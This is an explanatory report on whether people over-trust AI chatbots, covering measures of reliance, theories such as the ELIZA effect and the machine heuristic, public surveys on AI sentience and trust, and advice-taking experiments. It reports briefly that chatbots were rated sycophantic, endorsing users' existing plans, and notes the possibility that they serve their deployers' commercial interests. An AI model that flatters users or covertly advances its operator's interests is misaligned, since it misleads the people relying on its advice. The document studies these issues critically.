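# Do people over-trust AI chatbots they see as sentient or impartial?

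## What over-trust is, how it is measured, and why it was expected

Over-trust in an AI chatbot is trust that goes beyond what the chatbot's accuracy warrants. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about symptoms, contracts, savings and quarrels that they would once have taken to a professional, a search engine or a friend. Much of the advice is good, but some is wrong, and readers often cannot tell which because the wrong advice tends to sound as confident as the rest.

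One explanation for why people might follow too much of a chatbot's advice is that they come to see it as sentient, meaning that it has feelings or awareness, and trust it as they would a friend who cares about them. A rival explanation is that they see a machine with no feelings and no side to take, and so treat its advice as impartial. Each explanation holds only if the perception is reasonably common and leads people to accept advice they would have done better to reject. These two conditions need separate evidence.

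The advice comes from a large language model, a neural network that engineers train on an enormous amount of writing, from books and scientific papers to social media. The network learns which words tend to follow which. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each time picking a token that is probable given everything before it. Developers also have people rate the model's answers, then train the model further to produce the kinds of answer that rate well. The review *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) points out that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the answer. It adds that raters tend to like agreeable, fluent and confident answers, so training on their ratings rewards those qualities along with correctness. Accurate training text and raters who prefer correct answers both make correct answers more likely, so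 the review overstates its case when it argues that truth plays no part in the process.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that work on chatbots still cites, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that another agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In research on advice, this usually means believing that the adviser will be right or act well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what a person then does with the advice, such as following, ignoring or checking it.

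Lee and See link trust and reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it, but has no time to engage it or finds that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A person can also distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. With chatbots, the gap between attitude and behaviour can be wide. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports the preference in its title, yet participants gave no more or less to charity after advice from a language model than after advice from a person or no advice.

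Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both were problems long before chatbots. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

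Calibration is the match between trust, or reliance, and how good the adviser is. Lee and See picture it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the system's capability, with over-trust above the line and distrust below it. Whether someone over-trusts a source therefore depends on how good the source is as well as how much they trust it. Someone who follows 90% of the answers from a source that is right 95% of the time is, if anything, a little too wary, while someone who half-believes a source that is right 20% of the time trusts it far too much. Survey figures for trust, however high, cannot establish over-trust without a measure of how often the chatbot is right on the questions those people ask it.

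Even that comparison can mislead if it uses only averages. Lee and See add two further properties of well-placed trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether that trust attaches to particular functions or to the whole system. A chatbot might translate a letter perfectly and, in the next answer, cite a court case that does not exist. A user who trusted both answers equally, at a level that matched the chatbot's average accuracy, would trust the translation too little and the citation too much.

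Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, make a related distinction between trust, a psychological state, and trustworthiness, a property that a system has or lacks. They argue that in a factory, training, certification and long observation of the machine keep trust roughly in line with trustworthiness. Chatbot users get little of this. Gulati and Oliver conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial machinery. They base this conclusion on older psychology and call for studies to measure the gap.

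### How experiments measure reliance

In most experiments on reliance, a participant answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then keeps or changes the original answer. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured, from behaviour, whether people relied on an AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered before they saw the advice.

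When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 200 kilometres apart, the adviser says 300, and she settles on 250. She has moved 50 of a possible 100 kilometres, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes the weight as the fraction of the distance from first forecast to recommendation that the revision covers. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give this woman a weight of 2.) The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, negative when somebody moves away from the advice, and greater than 1 when somebody overshoots it. It also doesn't measure the quality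 of the advice, since moving halfway towards an estimate scores 0.5 whether that estimate is terrible or excellent.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers measure reliance by the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which a person drops their own answer for the adviser's. They must exclude cases of initial agreement, because those don't show whether the person relied on the adviser. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own answer.

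An invented example shows what the switch rate leaves out. Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions with two options, and each gets 60 right unaided. The adviser disagrees with each of them on 40 questions. In each person's 40 disagreements, the adviser is right 25 times and the person is right 15 times, since with only two options one of them must be right. On the 60 questions where the person and the adviser agree, both are right 45 times and both are wrong 15 times. Ana and Ben then revise their answers.

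| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers where adviser agreed | 45 | 45 |
| Switches to a right answer (25 chances) | 15 | 22 |
| Switches to a wrong answer (15 chances) | 9 | 2 |
| Own right answer kept (15 chances) | 6 | 13 |
| Final score out of 100 | 66 | 80 |
| Switch rate | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Ben and Ana switch at the same rate, but Ben gains 20 points from the advice and Ana gains six. Ana would have scored higher by copying the adviser every time, since the adviser scores 70. The switch rate alone therefore cannot show over-reliance, because it measures how often people switch but not whether they switch at the right times.

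One way to fix this is to split the switch rate into two measures. Ten of the 22 studies, including *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), report relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person who started with the wrong answer switched to the adviser's right one. Nine also report relative self-reliance, the share in which a person who started with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice. Ana scores 60% on relative AI reliance and 40% on relative self-reliance, while Ben scores 88% and 87%. Ana's low self-reliance score reflects over-reliance that the switch rate did not reveal.

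Guo and colleagues instead measure how much each kind of mistake lowers the score. If a sufficiently careful person could have told good advice from bad every time, the best possible score would be 85, which takes 25 switches, all of them correct. Someone who made exactly 24 switches, as Ana did, could still reach 84. Of the 19 points by which Ana falls short of 85, she therefore loses one by switching too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 18 by switching on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. If instead nothing in the questions gives any clue as to who is right, the sensible policy is to side with the adviser in every dispute, because the adviser is right in 25 of the 40. By that standard Ana's 60% is too low and she under-relies, even though nine of her switches took her from a right answer to a wrong one. Guo and colleagues point to the same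 puzzle in the published literature, where human–AI teams do worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance, yet most of the observed errors come from people accepting the AI's mistakes.

Two experimenters could report very different rates of over-reliance from the same data, without either making a mistake, if they define it differently. On the 15 questions where Ana and the adviser share a wrong answer, she keeps her answer. The older way of counting, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts these cases as over-reliance because a wrong final answer agrees with wrong advice. This raises Ana's count from nine to 24 and Ben's from two to 17.

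The three-step design also often differs from ordinary use, because it requires people to commit to an answer before they see any advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax form very often has no answer to switch from, and having to think of one first may well make people more resistant to advice than usual. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI's part rather than building a working system. Stakes are also usually low, and the review cites evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them.

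Trust questionnaires do not resolve these difficulties. Many of the same studies also collect ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not reliably show whether reliance was appropriate. A participant may rate a system highly simply because it agreed with them.

### Theories that predict over-trust

People have expected users to trust talking machines too much for about as long as such machines have existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. The paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains in full how it worked. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, used a template linked to the keyword to break the sentence up, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, given "It seems that you hate me", it kept the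 last part, swapped the pronouns and asked what made the user think so. If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum thought ELIZA worked because of what its users assumed about it. When a therapist asks a patient to talk about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. They credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, all of which, Weizenbaum wrote, were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues from the historical record that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines. Weizenbaum's first paper, published in 1962 about a program that played a simple board game, was already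 titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent".

The ELIZA effect is named after the program ELIZA. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) follows Douglas Hofstadter in describing it as people's tendency to attribute far more complicated processes and abilities to a system that converses in ordinary language than it has. Some writers extend the term to the attribution of consciousness, for which ELIZA is a useful test case because hardly anyone thinks it was conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) assessed ELIZA under a range of theories of consciousness, starting with a one in six probability that it was conscious under each, and the final probability was no higher than 0.03 under any of them. If the ELIZA effect is real and strong, we would expect users to trust a chatbot because of how it talks, largely regardless of how often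 it is right. It is less clear how well this applies to current chatbots. ELIZA had almost no abilities, whereas a modern language model has many, so a user who credits it with knowledge of medicine is making a much smaller mistake than one who credited ELIZA with it.

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two professors of communication at Stanford, proposed in their book *The Media Equation* that people treat computers as social actors. People asked by a computer to rate its performance gave kinder ratings than people who rated it from a different machine, as though to spare its feelings. Yet *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) stresses that users knew the machine did not warrant such treatment. If this is right, a chatbot could influence people as a companion does even while they sincerely deny that it has a mind, and questionnaires about sentience would miss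 the effect.

The teammates experiment was also an early test of advice-taking. Fifty-six students ranked twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, discussed each item with a computer, and ranked them again. The computer's ranking reflected no expertise, because the software derived it mechanically from the student's. An item the student placed second, for example, appeared fifth on the computer's list. Nass and colleagues told half the students that they would be evaluated jointly with the computer. Those students moved their final rankings significantly further towards the computer's and judged its information to be of higher quality, although the information was identical for everyone. Telling students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with a "blue computer" had no effect. The study can't show whether the students over-relied on the computer, because nobody scored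 their rankings for correctness.

Later work has weakened the original theory. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as human. She suggests that the effect may hold only for new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* builds on that suggestion and expects the theory to apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social signals than desktop computers. But if novelty drives the effect, it should fade as chatbots become ordinary, and results from their first years would not hold for later ones.

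Neither theory distinguishes between kinds of mind, but the distinction matters a good deal for the question of sentience. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 surveys in which people compared thirteen characters in pairs, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain or planning, or a personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Ratings of the 18 mental capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy. Agency accounted for 8% and included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought, which comes close to what people usually mean by intelligence. A character could rate high on one dimension and low on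 the other. For example, respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience.

Experience and agency also went with different moral attitudes. The more experience people saw in a character, the more it would pain them to harm it (a correlation of 0.85), while the more agency they saw, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (0.82). Gray and colleagues did not ask whose advice people would take, but their findings suggest that seeing intelligence in a chatbot should raise trust in its answers, because a good adviser needs memory, thought and planning, which all belong to intelligence. Seeing experience in it should, in the first place, make people reluctant to hurt it. Perceived feelings would raise reliance on advice only through some further step, perhaps the thought that a being that can feel can also care about the person asking, and experiments have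 to show that people take that step. The surveys also put the ability to recognise emotions under agency, so a user can believe that a chatbot reads human feelings well without believing that it has any.

The expectation that people over-trust chatbots they see as impartial rests on what the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic. This is a rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people because they follow fixed procedures and have no emotions or personal interests. Someone who applies it trusts a chatbot for being a machine, before reading its answer. The heuristic should weaken as a chatbot becomes more lifelike, because jokes and expressions of sympathy make it seem less mechanical, while the ELIZA effect should grow stronger. Experiments can test these opposite predictions. The heuristic fits language models rather badly, because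 they can pick up human biases from the writing and ratings they learn from, and they don't follow a fixed list of rules that anyone could inspect.

Two further ideas apply to machine advisers in general, whether or not people believe the machines have feelings. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer a human forecaster, even one who had done worse. Jennifer Logg and colleagues responded in 2019 with algorithm appreciation, after finding that people moved numerical estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and most of Logg's had not. Together they suggest that people will give a chatbot's advice considerable weight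 at first and much less after catching an error, so their trust will depend heavily on how often they catch errors.

People may over-trust chatbots simply because the answers read well. Gulati and Oliver list fluent language first among the things that produce trust, ahead of human-like cues, and also include quick, consistent replies and convenience. Readers take smooth, grammatical, relevant prose as a sign of competence. This works well enough with human writers, because writing good prose takes effort and often goes with knowledge. People can trust fluent answers without believing that the chatbot has feelings or is neutral, so fluency is a rival to both explanations. Any experiment that makes a chatbot seem more human by rewriting its answers may also change their fluency.

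### Whether a chatbot can seem both sentient and impartial

Taken at face value, the two routes to over-trust, seeing a chatbot as sentient and seeing it as impartial, cannot both operate in one person at the same moment. A being that feels has moods, attachments and fears, which people who rely on the machine heuristic assume a machine lacks. Someone who sees a chatbot as sentient therefore loses one of the reasons for thinking it objective. On the dimensions used by Gray and colleagues, a chatbot trusted as a friend is high in both intelligence and experience, while one trusted as a machine is high in intelligence and low in experience, much where their respondents placed God.

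A population can include both people who see a chatbot as sentient and people who see it as impartial, and one person can drift from one view to the other within an evening. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because people call chatbots "impartial" in at least three senses.

Impartiality can mean that the chatbot has no emotions, so neither irritation nor affection influences what it tells people. Seeing a chatbot as sentient contradicts seeing it as impartial in this sense.

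Impartiality can mean that the chatbot does not judge the person asking. Gulati and Oliver observe that text chat removes facial expressions and gaze, which reduces much of the fear of looking foolish, so people disclose more and trust more readily. A user who believes a chatbot has feelings might still value it for this, as many people value a friend who feels a great deal and condemns nothing. This trust may even improve the advice if a person who isn't embarrassed describes their symptoms fully. But the fact that a chatbot doesn't disapprove of a question is no evidence that its answer is right.

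Impartial can also mean having no side and no interest in the outcome. A sentient being can be impartial in this sense too, as an umpire is supposed to be. A chatbot without feelings isn't necessarily impartial, because a program can serve the interests of whoever runs it without feeling anything. Gulati and Oliver suggest that users think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson working for the company that deploys it, and they mention plans to put advertising into chatbots' answers. Their comparison is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of bias, but it shows how somebody could be right that a chatbot has no emotions and still be wrong to infer that it is impartial.

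These senses are hard to separate when measuring trust. A participant who agrees that a chatbot is "objective" might mean any of them. If trust falls after an experimenter gives the chatbot an emotional voice, the experimenter cannot tell whether participants now suspect it of bias, expect it to judge them, or find the voice irritating. A cleaner test would change one perception at a time, keep the wording of the advice fixed, make some of that advice wrong, and count switches to right and to wrong answers separately.

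## Surveys: how many people think chatbots are sentient, and how many trust them

About one in six American adults says that some existing AI is sentient, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit research group, has put a set of 86 questions to a new nationally representative sample five times since 2021. The share was 18% in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and 17% in November 2026. Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, so the true share may have fallen by as much as five points or risen by as much as three.

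Other surveys have produced figures of a third, two thirds and three quarters for what sounds like the same belief. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

### Saying yes and not ruling it out

The Sentience Institute asks "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient?" and offers the answers yes, no and not sure. Respondents who say yes are making a definite claim, but it may not be about chatbots, because they could be thinking of a humanoid robot or an AI kept in a laboratory. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 29% of adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

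In Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), participants read a short description of ChatGPT and then rated whether it could have conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Two thirds (67%) gave it some possibility of consciousness and 33% gave it none. The University of Waterloo announced the study in *Is AI conscious?* (2024), whose headline gives the answer as "Most people say yes". That goes well beyond the data, because a respondent who thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious can mark 5 out of 100 and still count towards the two thirds. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a larger Polish survey that also used a 1–100 scale, found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT, so the high figure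 is not due to a small sample.

The two kinds of survey agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that when the Sentience Institute asked Americans in 2024 whether a sentient AI exists, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. Together, the yes and unsure answers make up 55%, which is not far from two thirds. The 17% seems the better guide for the theory that people trust a chatbot as they would a friend who cares about them, since a faint suspicion that ChatGPT might feel something is a poor reason to take its advice on a mortgage. Neither figure measures how many people respond to a chatbot socially without believing that it has a mind.

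A third way of asking gives a figure in between. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public opinion to inform how AI is governed, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues with about 1,000 people at a time from around 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 36.3% of participants have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That figure could include people who felt understood but never thought the chatbot was conscious. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* nevertheless reports that one in three people "believe that their AI might be conscious".

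| Survey | Respondents | Belief or experience counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentience Institute, 2026 | 1,344 US adults | Some existing robot or AI is sentient | 17% |
| Agnew, Global Dialogues, 2025 | 1,023 people worldwide | An AI has at some time understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36% |
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2024 | 300 US adults | ChatGPT has some possibility of conscious experience | 67% |
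| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | ChatGPT has at least minimal consciousness | 74% |

Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, also reports what people said gave them that impression. Forty-five participants agreed that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected", and 38 agreed that it selected the tasks they needed, though neither comment has much to do with feelings. When the project asked what would persuade people that an AI was conscious, 58.3% found it convincing when an AI asked spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity, and 54.3% when it learned and adapted over time, but only 36.5% when it expressed empathy. If these answers are a fair guide, a chatbot that seems to learn will convince more users that it is conscious than one that expresses empathy.

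Survey results also depend on where respondents are recruited. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to one sample from the polling firm Ipsos and its partners and another from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. On Prolific, only 11% said that sentient AI exists and 64% said that it does not. The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and less religious, but the measured demographic differences did not explain why they saw less mind in AI. Many studies of how people perceive AI minds recruit from Prolific, so their participants are probably more sceptical than the general public.

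### Whether using chatbots makes people see a mind in them

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. In the university's announcement, Colombatto took the results as evidence that "a conversation alone" can lead people to see a mind. But the survey measured use and belief only once, and people who already suspect ChatGPT has a mind may talk to it more.

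Other surveys give reason to doubt that using chatbots strongly increases belief in their sentience. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), Pew found that the share of US adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The Sentience Institute found that more people saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the number had fallen back to its 2021 level, and people also felt less socially connected to AI. Similarly, 64% of the Prolific participants had held a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the Ipsos sample, yet fewer of them believed in sentient AI. The two samples differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, and a national trend can hide opposite changes in different people. Still, if talking to chatbots convinced many people that they were sentient, that belief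 should have become more common over five years of growing use.

The kind of chatbot people use may matter more than how many hours they use it. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app marketed as a companion, which users can name and make a friend or romantic partner. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Twenty-eight of the Replika users (27.7%) thought AI was already sentient, compared with nine of the ChatGPT users (8.9%). These heavy ChatGPT users believed in AI sentience about half as often as the general public, but nine people is too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers recruited partly through Prolific.

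The survey also measured two kinds of trust. Affective trust is trust in a relationship, and one statement used to measure it was about being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot. Cognitive trust is trust in performance, and one of its statements was about taking the chatbot's advice on school and work. Replika users rated their own chatbot as far more sentient and scored much higher on affective trust (an average of 5.74 against 4.03), but they scored almost the same on cognitive trust (4.56 against 4.49). People who see feelings in a chatbot therefore appear more willing to confide in it but no more willing to take its advice, which would be evidence against the theory that perceived sentience leads to over-reliance.

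That reading is open to question because Replika users may regard their chatbot as less capable than ChatGPT. If so, equal trust in its advice could mean that perceived feelings made up the difference. Replika users were also older, less educated and more depressed on average than the comparison group. They agreed more with statements such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit", so people inclined to see minds in machines may have chosen Replika for that reason. Users might also credit a chatbot with feelings because they have grown fond of it. Separating these explanations takes studies that record both what people believe about a chatbot's mind and how they use its advice, as *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) did.

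### Chatbots compared with doctors, friends and politicians

The best-known figure on trust in chatbots is the Global Dialogues Index's claim that 58% of people trust them more than their elected representatives. The claim is based on separate ratings of chatbots and officials. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in one round said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said so of elected officials. The share who trusted their chatbot but not officials could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 58%. When the project asked for a direct comparison, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

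Agnew reports 44.2% trust in faith and community leaders and 56.6% in chatbots. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, only family doctors and public research institutions scored higher than chatbots. AI companies scored about 34%, but the questions differed. Participants rated chatbots on whether they act in the participants' best interests, and companies on whether they do what is right. Neither question was about accuracy, so a person can trust a chatbot to act in their best interests and still doubt what it tells them about a drug interaction.

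The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but a round of 1,052 people from 68 countries averages about 15 people per country, and all of them were able and willing to join an online discussion about AI. Polls that aim to represent one country find less trust. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found in a poll for *The Economist* that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35% trusted it a fair amount or more. A CNN poll in June found that 69% had little or no trust in AI developers to act in their users' interests. The gap between the American and global results may reflect the country, but it may equally reflect the difference between asking about "AI", which can bring to mind layoffs and killer robots, and asking people about the chatbot they chose and use.

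Friends are a more natural comparison for someone deciding whose advice to take. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) asked 289 Chinese and 288 American adults aged 18 to 50 to rate AI and various people from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 5 (very trustworthy). The instructions gave chatbots and Siri as examples of "disembodied" AI. In both countries, participants trusted such AI much less than family, familiar relatives and close friends. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.93 in China and 0.97 in the United States; researchers usually call 0.8 large. Participants in both countries trusted such AI much more than they trusted strangers. Chinese participants trusted ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives clearly less than AI, while Americans trusted them about as much as AI.

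That American tie calls for some caution because the researchers averaged the ratings for ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives, which were only weakly related among Americans (a reliability of 0.38, when 0.7 is a common minimum). The average may therefore describe neither group well. The scale also doesn't specify what the trust is for. Somebody might trust a friend to keep a secret and a chatbot to explain a tax form, and a single rating of trustworthiness can't distinguish these kinds of trust.

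### Impartiality and other reasons

More people probably see AI as impartial than as sentient, at least in the United States, but they are still a minority. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do four things. Thirty-two per cent trusted it a great deal (8%) or a fair amount (24%) to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trusted it not much or not at all. Trust was lower for ethical decisions (23%) and higher for accurate information (47%). At least 15% of respondents must therefore trust AI to be accurate without trusting it to be unbiased, so their trust rests on something other than perceived impartiality.

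People may trust chatbots because they think them competent. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), a July poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 44% said that AI is better than humans at answering questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% said that it is worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse. People who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on both. Current models do contain more factual knowledge than any one person, so these beliefs are sensible, and the poll alone is not evidence of over-trust.

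CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*, a secondhand account of the Global Dialogues results, includes a question closer to impartiality. Asked who would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, almost 40% of participants chose an AI system and about 31% chose a person. Only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the decision. Hasan Aljabbouli, a computer scientist at New York University, suggested that people may see AI as more impartial than political or corporate actors, and he also cited its constant availability and plain language. The impartiality explanation is his conjecture, not a reason the respondents gave.

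In interviews, users described a different kind of impartiality, that of a listener who doesn't judge them. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users and found that both groups liked humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, along with qualities that no human has, such as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. Many had formed deep attachments to the chatbot while denying that it was sentient. The Global Dialogues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Most participants did not believe that AI genuinely cares about them, but one in five would rely on its emotional support even knowing that it wasn't "genuine".

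People who trust others less do not consistently trust AI more, so on this evidence, seeing other people as biased or self-serving explains little of the trust in AI. Zhang and colleagues found that in both countries, people who trusted others more also tended to trust AI more, though some of the correlations were as weak as 0.15. Another survey, *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, found that people with more faith in others' goodwill and honesty trusted AI less, but the relationship was weaker than the researchers had expected. Some people give high ratings to everything on a questionnaire, which would push such correlations upwards.

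### Distrust and use

Many Americans use chatbots, even though wariness of AI is common. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, yet 24% used chatbots daily. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, but adults under 50 were more likely than older adults to use chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June, in which more people said that chatbots hurt those who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than said that they help. In the Global Dialogues, however, two thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month.

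People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to whether they will consult it, and consulting it is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. Two people with the same opinion of AI may both ask a chatbot about a rash, but one may then phone a doctor while the other relies on the answer. Pollsters rarely find out whether people followed the chatbot's advice or whether the advice was good.

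The health research organisation KFF found in 2026 that 29% of Americans used AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell what was true from what was false in the health information a chatbot gave them, but the poll didn't test whether they could. Those who are right about this can use chatbots heavily and come to little harm. For the others, confidence in their own judgement could lead them to follow bad advice, even if they tell a pollster that they don't trust AI.

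## Experiments that compare advice from AI with advice from people

Participants followed AI advice more than human advice in some experiments and followed both about equally in others. When the subject was health, they rated a nurse above a chatbot. These experiments therefore do not show that people generally rely more on AI advice. Participants' stated preferences between advisers would not have predicted how much each adviser influenced them.

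### Preferring an adviser and being moved by one

The experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* is fairly close to ordinary use of a chatbot, because participants held live conversations with their advisers. The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific and kept 572, including those who served as advisers. Participants who were not advisers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they would have.

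Participants rated ChatGPT higher than the human advisers on seven-point scales for trustworthiness (5.64 against 4.35) and rationality (5.82 against 4.45), and they found its advice more convincing. They also rated it as more sycophantic (5.68 against 4.81), meaning that it agreed with their first opinion and reassured them about it. This doesn't seem to have bothered them, since the more sycophantic they found an adviser of either kind, the less manipulative they thought that adviser was.

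People donated £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without talking to either. None of these differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely if ChatGPT and the human advisers had the same effect on donations as if their effects differed. The evidence that ChatGPT had no effect is weaker, because the figures are compatible with anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1 compared with no advice.

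The transcripts help to explain why donations were so similar when ratings were so different. ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation, about eight times as many as the human advisers, and was much more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for a recommendation. But when advisers suggested an amount, the average was almost the same, £36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from people. ChatGPT also endorsed what the participant was already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and even someone who trusts an adviser completely has no reason to change a plan the adviser endorses. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, with no participant involved, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so participants seem to have influenced ChatGPT more than it influenced them.

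The human advisers in this experiment were easy to outperform because they were other Prolific participants, not experts on charity, and some gave only short, low-effort answers. Of the participants who received human advice, 36% did not believe they were talking to a human, despite the researchers' assurance, but leaving them out did not change the main results. Because there is no correct donation, the experiment can't show whether anybody relied on the advice too much.

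Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, found a similar gap between preference and influence, this time in people who preferred human advice. In two studies with 716 participants in total, people said which kind of adviser they preferred and played an investment game with real incentives. They received either AI or human advice over 32 rounds in one study and 26 in the other (the design is described in a poster by Musso and Kappes, 2023). Participants made similar use of AI and human advice, even if they had said they preferred a human. Different psychological factors predicted people's preferences and their use of advice, so Musso suggested that the two are independent. But they can't be wholly independent, because people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred.

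A newer study from the same university (now City St George's, University of London) also found that disliking AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions, according to pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* ("AI sceptics not protected from its influence"). The headline makes this sound like a danger, but Musso presented the earlier result as an opportunity, because AI could improve the financial decisions even of people who are averse to it. Whether this influence helps or harms people depends on how good the advice is.

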